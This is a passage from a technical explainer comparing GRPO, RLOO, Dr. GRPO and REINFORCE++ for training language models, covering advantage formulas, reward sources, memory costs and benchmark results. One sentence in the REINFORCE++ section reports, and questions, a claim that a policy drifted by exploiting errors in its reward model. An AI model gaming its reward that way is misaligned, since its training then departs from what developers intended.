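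*Math-Shepherd* acknowledges that such labels are noisy. An incorrect step can get a hard label of 1 if one continuation still reaches the correct answer.

The reward model was therefore trained on responses judged by a rule, but the model itself, a neural network, supplied the rewards during the GRPO run. The questions had known answers, so a program could in principle have scored the policy's responses directly. Shao and colleagues consider the reward model's graded scores an advantage because they let the update reinforce or penalise responses to different degrees.

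Their evidence comes from a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters, on which GRPO did better than online rejection sampling fine-tuning. In that method, the current policy writes responses, a rule picks out the correct ones, and training makes those more likely to the same degree while ignoring the incorrect ones. GRPO differs both in using a learned reward and in making bad responses less likely. GRPO with a verifier would also make bad responses less likely, as the advantages of −1 in the table above show, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the reward model.

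It also doesn't show the effect of removing the critic, because Shao and colleagues did not include a PPO run. DeepSeek's later comparison on MATH is more informative about this. In that comparison, PPO came close to GRPO once λ was set to 1.

Shao and colleagues do separate the algorithm from the reward function in their theory, which describes every training method by its data source, reward function and algorithm. Their table of methods lists the reward function as "Rule" for rejection sampling fine-tuning and "Model" for both PPO and GRPO. The GRPO entry describes how they used the algorithm, which does not itself require a reward model. DeepSeek later used GRPO with both rule-based and learned rewards to train DeepSeek-R1.

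### Rewards for each step, and a reward model that keeps learning

Shao and colleagues tried two extensions, and both give the reward model a bigger part.

In the first, a process reward model scores every step of a response instead of only the whole. GRPO then pools all the step scores in the group, which we can call R, and normalises each score by the mean and standard deviation of the pool. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones:

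$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\, \text{step } j \text{ ends at or after } t} \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Take a group of two responses with two steps each. Both list the primes correctly, but one then makes a mistake in the addition. Suppose the reward model gives 0.9 to every correct step and 0.1 to the mistaken one:

| | Score for the list | Score for the addition | Advantage in the list | Advantage in the addition |
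|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Response with a mistake | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.15 | −1.73 |

The tokens of the mistaken step now have the most negative advantage. The correct list before it also has a negative advantage, because the sum includes the steps that follow. With one reward per response, every token of the second response would have an advantage of −1.

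On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better with a score for each step than with one score per response. Step scores restore some of the information about which parts of a response were good, which GRPO lost when it removed the critic. But step scores are part of the reward, so they change the training goal, while a critic used purely as a baseline can supply this information without changing it.

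The normalisation can also change the goal. It subtracts the pool's mean once per remaining step, and the number of remaining steps depends on what the policy writes, so the total subtracted is not a valid baseline. If one response has three steps that score 0.5 each and another has a single step that scores 0.6, the raw totals are 1.5 and 0.6, which favours the longer response. Subtracting the pool's mean of 0.525 from each score changes the totals to −0.075 and +0.075, so training favours the shorter response instead.

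The second extension retrains the reward model. Shao and colleagues reason that a reward model trained on an early policy's responses may not be good enough to guide a later policy. In iterative GRPO, they build new training data for the reward model from the current policy's responses, then continue its training on a mixture that includes 10% of the older data. The current policy also becomes the new reference model, so the KL penalty starts again from zero. They tried two rounds on the 7-billion-parameter model and report a significant improvement, especially in the first round.

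In this version, the reward model is updated during training, as a critic is. But updating the reward model changes which responses the policy is trained to favor, whereas updating a critic improves its estimate of the expected reward.

### How much memory each removal saves

Memory use depends mostly on whether a model is being trained. The usual estimate for a model in training is 16 bytes per parameter. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into limited memory, counts 2 bytes for the 16-bit weights, 2 for the gradients, and 12 for Adam, the standard optimizer, which stores a 32-bit copy of the weights and two running averages at 4 bytes each. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same convention. A frozen model needs only 2 bytes per parameter, for its 16-bit weights.

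With 7 billion parameters, a model in training therefore takes 112 GB and a frozen one 14 GB. If all four of PPO's models have that size, the totals are:

| Setup | Policy | Critic | Reward model | Reference model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | 112 | – | 14 | 14 | 140 GB |
| PPO with a verifier | 112 | 112 | – | 14 | 238 GB |
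| GRPO with a verifier | 112 | – | – | 14 | 126 GB |

Removing the critic saves 112 GB, or 44% of PPO's total. Removing only the reward model saves 14 GB, or about 6%. The two savings are additive because neither network has to be in memory for the other to run.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The run trains all the weights of the policy and the critic. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far less memory, and the critic's share shrinks accordingly.
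- The totals cover all GPUs together, with nothing moved to ordinary computer memory.
- They leave out the intermediate results of each computation (activations) and the memory that the policy needs while generating text.
- The verifier takes up no significant memory. A judge model would, and a large one could need more than the reward model it replaces.
- The reward model stays frozen. Iterative GRPO needs 112 GB for it while it is learning, though not necessarily at the same time as the policy.

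The assumption that the models are equal in size affects the estimated saving most. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, while its critic and reward model had 6 billion each. By the same arithmetic, that setup needs about 3,260 GB, and removing the critic would save only 96 GB, or 3%.

Measurements support the basic accounting. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared PPO runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the critic either learning or frozen. Freezing it should save 14 bytes per parameter, or 7.0 GB on each of their eight GPUs. Peak reserved memory fell by 9.4 GB per GPU, and they attribute the extra 2.4 GB or so to activations from the critic's training. The table above therefore probably understates the memory saved by removing a critic.

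Simple comparisons of total memory can mislead, however. In the experiments of *OR Else* (2026), PPO training took about 5.5 to 6 GB and GRPO training about 4 GB, even though both used a reward model. The paper warns against crediting GRPO with the difference, because the GRPO runs moved most of the reward model to the computer's main memory when it was not in use and limited responses to 64 tokens, compared with 128 for PPO.

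### The cost of sampling a group

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) states that GRPO roughly halves memory and compute. The memory estimate is about right if the critic is as large as the policy, but the compute estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out the time the policy spends generating responses.

Li and colleagues timed the parts of a PPO step. The median step took 582 seconds, including 181 to generate responses, 151 to update the critic and 38 to compute the critic's predictions. A method without a critic would save the time spent on updates and predictions, about a third of the step. It could then process roughly one and a half times as many responses in the same time, assuming the rest of the step grows in proportion to their number.

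GRPO requires at least two responses per prompt, whereas PPO can work with one. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* that computation grows in proportion to the number of responses in the group. Each additional response also needs a reward. A simple answer check takes little compute, but a reward model has to process the whole text.

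A GRPO training run can avoid extra computation by keeping the total number of responses fixed and using fewer prompts, which makes each batch less varied. With 1,024 responses per batch, PPO could take one response to each of 1,024 prompts, while GRPO with groups of 64 covers only 16 prompts.

Zhu and colleagues reduce sampling by randomly skipping some of the prompts whose most recent responses had small advantages. They also leave some low-advantage responses out of the update and give the remaining data more weight to keep the average gradient correct. On MATH with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this made training 2.37 times as fast as ordinary GRPO.

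GRPO's extra sampling can outweigh the savings from removing the critic, depending on how much compute each response takes and how many responses the run can generate. Wei and colleagues tested this with agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, where one attempt can take up to 64 turns. Generating the attempts accounted for about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time. PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512, and needed 91 GPU-hours compared with 342, including the time spent training the critic. With 2,048 attempts per batch, the two methods performed equally well and GRPO used 18–29% less compute. Wei and colleagues trained each of these agents only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

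## RLOO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++ compared on baseline and reward source

Like GRPO, RLOO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++ train a language model without a critic. They differ from GRPO mainly in how they turn rewards into advantages. In the original experiments, RLOO used a reward model, Dr. GRPO used a verifier, and REINFORCE++ used both, in separate runs.

### RLOO

RLOO is short for REINFORCE leave-one-out. The policy writes G responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each response is the mean reward of the others:

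$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The reward model gave the four responses to the primes prompt scores of 2.0, 0.5, −0.5 and 2.0. RLOO's baseline for the first response is the average of the other three scores, 0.67, so the response's advantage is 1.33. The other three advantages are −0.67, −2.0 and 1.33. Because a response's own reward never enters its baseline, the baseline doesn't change the average update. RLOO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if the reward model's scores were ten times as large, the advantages would be too.

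The estimator is older than its use with reward models. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, applied it to a model for the Travelling Salesman Problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. A program can calculate a route's length, so this task needs no reward model. In their slides for *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), they credit the formula to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende.

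Ahmadian and colleagues brought RLOO to language models in 2024. They treat a whole response as a single action, because the reward model scores only finished responses. Their version has no clipping and no separate advantages for tokens. With two responses per prompt, the update reduces to:

$$\frac{R_1 - R_2}{2}\,\nabla\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

This makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, in proportion to the gap between their rewards.

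The KL penalty is part of the reward, as in PPO, but RLOO computes it once for the whole response:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty on one response therefore affects the baselines of the others. Suppose the logarithm is 10 for the first response to the primes prompt and 0 for the rest. With β = 0.03, the first response's reward falls from 2.0 to 1.7. The baseline for each of the other three falls by 0.1, so their advantages rise by 0.1. GRPO keeps the penalty outside the group's rewards, so the penalty on one response doesn't change the advantages of the others.

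### RLOO's results against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues used two datasets. TL;DR consists of Reddit posts with summaries, and Anthropic's HH consists of dialogues in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful response. The policies were Pythia-6.9B on both datasets and Llama-7B on HH. In each case the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, and all the reinforcement learning methods trained against that one reward model. GPT-4 then compared each policy's responses with those in the dataset. The win rates, in percent, were:

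| Method | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with GAE | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Simplified PPO, λ = 1 | Critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Running average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | The other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | Mean of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

With four responses per prompt, RLOO beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 percentage points. The last gap is probably due largely to a PPO run that went wrong, since its responses on HH averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO.

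The second and third rows are more useful for judging what a critic contributes. Simplified PPO uses the critic purely as a baseline, while REINFORCE replaces it with a running average that takes almost no computation. REINFORCE also treats the response as one action, but otherwise the two are very similar. REINFORCE did better by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points on the three tests. Differences this small may well be noise, since RLOO with two responses beat RLOO with four by 3.9 points on one of the tests. Still, these results show no sign that the critic helped. RLOO's larger lead is harder to interpret because it also drew more responses for each prompt.

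Ahmadian and colleagues mention as a limitation that they didn't try other rewards, such as BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that measure how much a text overlaps with a reference text. RLOO would have allowed these rewards. Later work has used RLOO both with and without a reward model. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B with RLOO and a reward model that another team had published. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also pairs RLOO with a trained reward model and uses two responses per prompt.

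*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), by contrast, reports RLOO runs in which the reward came from running tests on the policy's code. The trained model solved 41.0% of problems at the first attempt when the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and 40.8% when the reward gave partial credit for the share of tests passed.

Partial credit sped up early learning much more under GRPO than under RLOO. The researchers suspect that GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes the difference. Suppose one response in a group of four passes 20% of the tests and the others pass none. Its GRPO advantage is 1.73, the same as if it had passed all of them. Its RLOO advantage is 0.2, compared with 1 for a full pass.

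### Dr. GRPO and the two divisions

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the length of each response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both divisions bias the update. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes them and keeps the rest of GRPO, including the clipping. Its advantage is the reward minus the group mean, which gives 1.0, −0.5, −1.5 and 1.0 for the primes prompt.

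These are RLOO's advantages multiplied by three quarters. To see why, write $b_i$ for RLOO's baseline, the mean of the other rewards. The group's rewards add up to $R_i + (G-1)b_i$, so:

$$R_i - \text{mean}(R) = R_i - \frac{R_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

RLOO's advantage is therefore G/(G − 1) times Dr. GRPO's. The factor is 1.33 for a group of four and 1.016 for a group of 64. It is the same for every response and prompt, so it only changes the step size, much as a different learning rate would. The Adam optimizer mostly cancels such a factor because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. If the policy makes one update per batch and there is no KL penalty, RLOO and Dr. GRPO are the same algorithm apart from this constant.

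**Length.** In GRPO, every token's advantage is divided by the number of tokens in its response. Take a question that the policy gets right half the time, with a verifier that returns 1 or 0, and leave out the standard deviation for now. A correct response then has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. After the division by length, each token has this weight:

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
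|---|---|---|
| Correct response | +0.005 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong response | −0.005 | −0.0005 |

The verifier gives the same reward to short and long responses, but the update favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones, which it penalises least. The length divisor effectively changes the reward, which a baseline could not do, because the divisor depends on the response that the policy wrote.

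Responses often get longer when a model learns to reason through reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this growth to the length bias, though many people have taken the longer responses as a sign that the model is learning to reflect.

Removing the critic doesn't cause the length bias. Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including those in TRL and OpenRLHF, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. They fix the bias by dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length.

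**Standard deviation.** Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the effect exactly for rewards of 1 and 0. If k of the G responses are correct, the group's standard deviation is:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

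Ignoring response length, the update from this prompt is $\sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ in GRPO and $\sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ in Dr. GRPO, where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient of log-probability over the correct responses and $\bar{s}_-$ is the average over the wrong ones. Both methods move the policy from the wrong responses towards the correct ones, but by different amounts. With eight responses, σ is 0.5 if four are correct and 0.33 if only one is. GRPO therefore gives the harder prompt 66% of the weight of the evenly split one, while Dr. GRPO gives it 44%.

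With very large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the policy's success rate $p$ averaged over all questions. GRPO instead raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. Under GRPO's objective, going from 5% to 6% on one question counts about 2.2 times as much as going from 50% to 51% on another.

This division isn't obviously a defect. Dr. GRPO's objective is the better choice for maximizing average accuracy, but it may not be for someone who cares most about the hardest questions. When Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO raised success on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. But the division gives very easy questions the same extra weight as very hard ones. Using measured success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick estimate that it raises the two groups' combined share of the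 gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

### Dr. GRPO's experiments with a verifier

Liu and colleagues used a program called Math-Verify to give each response a reward of 1 if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They also set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0, so they needed no reference model. They considered the penalty unnecessary because it is meant to keep the policy close to text that a reward model can score accurately, whereas a rule that checks answers works equally well on unfamiliar text.

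These runs kept only the policy from PPO's four models. The group mean replaced the critic, the verifier replaced the reward model, and the reference model was unnecessary without a KL penalty. In the earlier memory estimate for 7-billion-parameter models, this reduces the total from 252 GB to 112 GB. The change of algorithm accounts only for the memory saved by removing the critic.

To test the fix, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length.

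The best-known Dr. GRPO result comes from a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 27 hours of Dr. GRPO training on eight A100 GPUs, the model solved 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems (13 of 30) and averaged 51.4% over the five benchmarks.

The untrained model averaged 26.5% with the prompt format used in training but 38.2% with no format, so some of the apparent gain only restored an ability that the format had suppressed. The result is still good evidence that a model can improve a lot at mathematics without a critic or a reward model. However, the published comparison has no GRPO run for this model, so it doesn't show how much removing the two divisions contributed.

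### REINFORCE++

GRPO, RLOO and Dr. GRPO all compare a response with others to the same prompt. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the whole batch. The paper's late 2025 revision describes two methods.

The plain form of REINFORCE++ can work with a single response per prompt. It puts the KL penalty in the reward, as PPO does, so the raw advantage of a token is the response's reward minus the penalties from that token onwards:

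$$A_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The algorithm then subtracts the mean of these values over the batch, typically 1,024 responses or more, and divides by their standard deviation. (An appendix describes the advantage as 0 at every token except the last. That doesn't fit the formula and would train only the last token, so it probably refers to the reward.)

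The second method, REINFORCE++ with baseline, is for tasks such as multi-step reasoning and needs several responses per prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward, as Dr. GRPO does, and then normalises the result over the batch.

To compare all the methods, we need a second prompt in the batch. Suppose the reward model gives its four responses 0, 0, 1 and −1. Over all eight responses the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.03. Ignoring the KL penalty, the advantages are:

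| Method | Primes prompt: 2.0, 0.5, −0.5, 2.0 | Second prompt: 0, 0, 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.94, −0.47, −1.41, 0.94 | 0, 0, 1.41, −1.41 |
| RLOO | 1.33, −0.67, −2.0, 1.33 | 0, 0, 1.33, −1.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.0, −0.5, −1.5, 1.0 | 0, 0, 1.0, −1.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1.46, 0, −0.97, 1.46 | −0.49, −0.49, 0.49, −1.46 |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | 1.11, −0.55, −1.66, 1.11 | 0, 0, 1.11, −1.11 |

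The best response to each of the two prompts scored 1 point above its group's mean. GRPO divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, so it gives one response an advantage of 0.94 and the other 1.41. Each of RLOO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++ with baseline gives the two responses equal advantages.

Plain REINFORCE++ gives quite different advantages. The response ending in 78 scores 0.5, which is below average for the primes prompt but equal to the batch mean, so its advantage is 0. *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (2026) points out that the batch mean is a biased estimate of the expected reward for any particular prompt. This makes the update noisier but doesn't bias the average update, since a baseline needn't be accurate.

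The extra noise can be severe with a reward model because its scores may contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If the reward model added 5 to every score for the second prompt, the batch mean would rise to 3. All four responses to the primes prompt would have negative advantages, between −0.46 and −1.60, and all four to the second prompt would have positive ones. The methods that subtract a group mean first would remove this constant.

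Hu and colleagues say that the plain form of REINFORCE++ works best with symmetric rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Without a KL penalty, normalising over the batch produces identical advantages from these rewards and from rewards of 1 and 0. The advantages differ if there is a penalty, because doubling the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers halves the penalty's relative weight.

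### The KL penalty in REINFORCE++ with baseline

REINFORCE++ with baseline takes the KL penalty out of the reward and puts it in the objective, as GRPO does, but with a different formula:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2$$

The average value of GRPO's penalty equals the KL divergence, but its average gradient doesn't equal the divergence's gradient. This is because the samples come from the policy, and GRPO's update leaves out how changing the policy changes which tokens it samples. Hu and colleagues show that the average gradient of the squared logarithm is the right one.

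The two penalties differ most for tokens that the policy has made very unlikely. For a token 100 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, GRPO's penalty adds 99β to the coefficient of the token's gradient, while the squared logarithm adds about 4.6β. The policy seldom generates such a token, but when it does, GRPO's penalty with β at 0.04 contributes about 4, compared with an advantage of around 1. For a token twice as likely under the policy, the contributions are −0.5β and −0.69β, so the two penalties are similar in ordinary cases.

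### The case against normalising within a group

Hu and colleagues give three arguments for dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's. They direct these arguments at both GRPO and RLOO, although RLOO, by their own formula, doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

REINFORCE++ proves that GRPO's advantage is biased, assuming normally distributed rewards. An unusually high or low reward increases the standard deviation of its own group, so GRPO shrinks exceptional rewards more than ordinary ones. In a batch of 1,000 responses, a single reward hardly affects the standard deviation. The argument is sound and applies whether the rewards come from a reward model or a rule.

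When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, GRPO's normalization can turn a tiny difference in reward into an advantage of ordinary size. If the scores are 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01, the last response gets an advantage of 1.73, and with a reward model a gap that small may be noise. REINFORCE++ also argues that advantages explode in such groups, but an advantage in a group of $G$ can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for a group of four.

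The third argument is that GRPO trains the policy to beat the other responses in its group rather than to earn a high reward overall, which leads to overfitting. Subtracting a group mean can't have this effect on its own because it doesn't change the direction of the average update, and REINFORCE++ with baseline also subtracts the group mean.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) uses "biased" in yet another sense. It considers only groups with at least one correct and one wrong response, because the others contribute nothing to the update. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, the mean reward in these mixed groups is about 0.15 for groups of eight, so the baseline is too high for a correct response. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this. But the average update of RLOO or Dr. GRPO, taken over all groups, still points in the right direction.

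### REINFORCE++ with a reward model and with rules

**With a reward model.** Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 varied prompts. Their reward model had learned from about 700,000 human comparisons. REINFORCE++ used one response per prompt, and GRPO and RLOO used four. ReMax, another critic-free method, used one ordinary response and a second one for the baseline, which the policy produced by always choosing its most probable token. The scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, were:

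| Method | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 44.6 | 866 |

GRPO and REINFORCE++ performed about equally well, so sampling four responses per prompt had no clear advantage over sampling one here. GRPO's reward rose faster, but its policy also drifted further from the reference model, which Hu and colleagues interpret as exploiting errors in the reward model. The benchmark scores give little support to this interpretation, since GRPO did no worse than REINFORCE++. The standard forms of the two methods also apply the KL penalty differently, which could explain some of the difference in drift.

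The remaining experiments used automatic, rule-based checks of the answers. In the most striking one, Hu and colleagues trained on only 30 AIME problems from 2024 and tested on those from 2025. GRPO reached 95.0% on the training problems but 0.0% on the new ones, while REINFORCE++, with several responses per prompt, reached 71.0% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts at each new problem, GRPO solved 0.4% and REINFORCE++ 40.0%. The difference is large, but hardly anyone would train a model on 30 problems, and REINFORCE++ had also fitted the training set less closely.

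The gaps were smaller with larger training sets. For a Qwen2.5-Math model trained on MATH, REINFORCE++ scored 21.0% on AIME problems and GRPO 19.0%. On held-out MATH problems, GRPO scored 73.0% and REINFORCE++ 72.0%. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7. GRPO trailed mainly on puzzles involving more people.

Hu and colleagues tested REINFORCE++ with baseline on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. The method averaged 24.1% over five competitions, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO with a critic. About 70% of its lead over GRPO came from AIME 2025 alone, and GRPO was slightly better on AIME 2024. Because the method differs from GRPO in both the normalisation and the KL penalty, the experiment can't separate their effects.

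ScaleRL, a much larger study, provides better evidence on normalisation. It tested normalising over the batch and within groups at a scale of 16,000 GPU-hours and, according to Hu and colleagues, found the batch version "slightly superior".

### Head-to-head comparisons from 2026

Several 2026 papers compared two or more of these methods under the same conditions, all with rule-based rewards. In most of them, the choice of method made little difference.

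*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, using a model with about 1 billion parameters. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% accuracy with one random seed and 54.4% with another, while GRPO reached 52.6%. The gap between the methods is about as large as the difference between the two seeds, and the runs were too short to show where each method would level off.

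The results for GRPO and REINFORCE++ were just as close. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on GSM8K under two answer formats. The final rewards were 0.754 and 0.767 with GRPO, and 0.758 and 0.754 with REINFORCE++, with a single seed. In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with GRPO and 49.4% with REINFORCE++. GRPO was ahead on two of the benchmarks, once by 5.6 points, and REINFORCE++ was ahead on the other three.

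The exception is *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), which penalized long responses in its reward. The researchers trained a small reasoning model that DeepSeek had derived from Qwen. GRPO shortened the model's responses by 65.2% but lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points, while REINFORCE++ shortened them by 50.4% and raised accuracy by 4.9 points. RLOO also worked well, and the researchers chose it for their final method.

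GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likely cause. If all four responses to an easy question are correct and the length penalty leaves them with rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A slightly longer correct response is then penalized about as strongly as a wrong response in a mixed group. RLOO's advantages for the same group range from 0.02 to −0.02. REINFORCE++ also keeps the differences small, because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which mostly reflects the much larger gap between right and wrong answers.

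*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends starting with plain GRPO and switching to Dr. GRPO if responses keep getting longer or easy prompts dominate. It expects RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". The guide presents the leave-one-out mean as RLOO's only change, but that change by itself just multiplies the advantage by the constant G/(G − 1). The results with length penalties suggest that omitting the division by the standard deviation matters more.

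### Baselines and rewards side by side

Like GRPO, RLOO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++ accept rewards from any source. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives numbered steps for RLOO and GRPO. In both, the policy generates G responses and a reward model scores them. The two procedures differ only after the scoring step.

The table includes PPO, as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, for comparison:

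| Method | Critic | Baseline | Normalisation | Reward in the original experiments | Rewards the method permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (InstructGPT) | Yes | Critic's prediction | None required | Reward model | Reward model, judge model or verifier |
| GRPO | No | Group mean | Group standard deviation, response length | Reward model | Reward model, judge model or verifier |
| RLOO | No | Mean of the other responses in the group | None | Reward model | Reward model, judge model or verifier |
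| Dr. GRPO | No | Group mean | None | Verifier | Reward model, judge model or verifier |
| REINFORCE++ | No | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Reward model for chat, rules for mathematics and logic | Reward model, judge model or verifier |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | No | Group mean | Batch mean and standard deviation | Rules | Reward model, judge model or verifier |

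## Removing the reward model while keeping the critic

PPO, like GRPO, can work without a reward model. Its critic learns to predict whatever rewards the policy's responses receive, so developers can replace the reward model with a verifier and keep the critic. The Allen Institute for AI did this with Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1. *Tulu 3* (2024) also introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training against a verifier.

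Each of the four combinations has a documented example:

| | With a critic | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model** | InstructGPT (PPO) | DeepSeekMath (GRPO) |
| **Verifier** | Tülu 3 (PPO) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with Dr. GRPO |

DeepSeek built the same separation into its training software, which has four modules according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The first module generates responses. The second runs the reward model and the reference model on them. The third computes rule-based rewards by executing code, matching answers or checking the format. The fourth loads the policy, along with a critic if the algorithm needs one, and updates their weights. DeepSeek's diagram labels the critic "optional". Switching from PPO to GRPO changes only the fourth module.

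### Tülu 3

Tülu 3 started from models already trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model. It then ran PPO on 29,946 prompts whose answers a program could check. About half were mathematics problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and the rest were instructions with checkable constraints, such as a minimum number of words.

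A correct response received a reward of 10 and an incorrect one 0, with a KL penalty for drift. A response that didn't finish within the length limit lost 10 points. The run used three models: the policy, the reference model and the critic.

The team still used a reward model to initialise the critic, which gave better results in a test on GSM8K than initialising it from the DPO model. They also tried adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's rewards, but this lowered GSM8K accuracy and made the average over all benchmarks more erratic. The difference between the two results makes sense because the critic keeps learning from the verifier's rewards and can correct its initial errors, while errors in the reward itself remain part of the training objective.

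The final results, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B before RLVR | Tülu 3 8B after | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B before RLVR | Tülu 3 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 56.4 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 75.2 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
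| Average of all benchmarks | 62.2 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all three skills that the verifiers tested, though its safety score fell. The gains at 70 billion parameters were small. The experiments didn't include a critic-free method, so they show that PPO works with a verifier but not how much the critic contributed.

The same researchers also used PPO with a learned reward model. In an early comparison, the starting model averaged 55.7, two PPO runs averaged 54.5 and 55.5, and the best DPO run averaged 57.3. In a later comparison, PPO came close to DPO but took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. They therefore used DPO to learn preferences and kept PPO mainly for verifiable rewards.

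Tülu 3 initialized its critic from a reward model and set λ to 0.95, the combination that made responses collapse in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Tülu 3 probably avoided the collapse because its responses were already short, at most 2,048 tokens, and the KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

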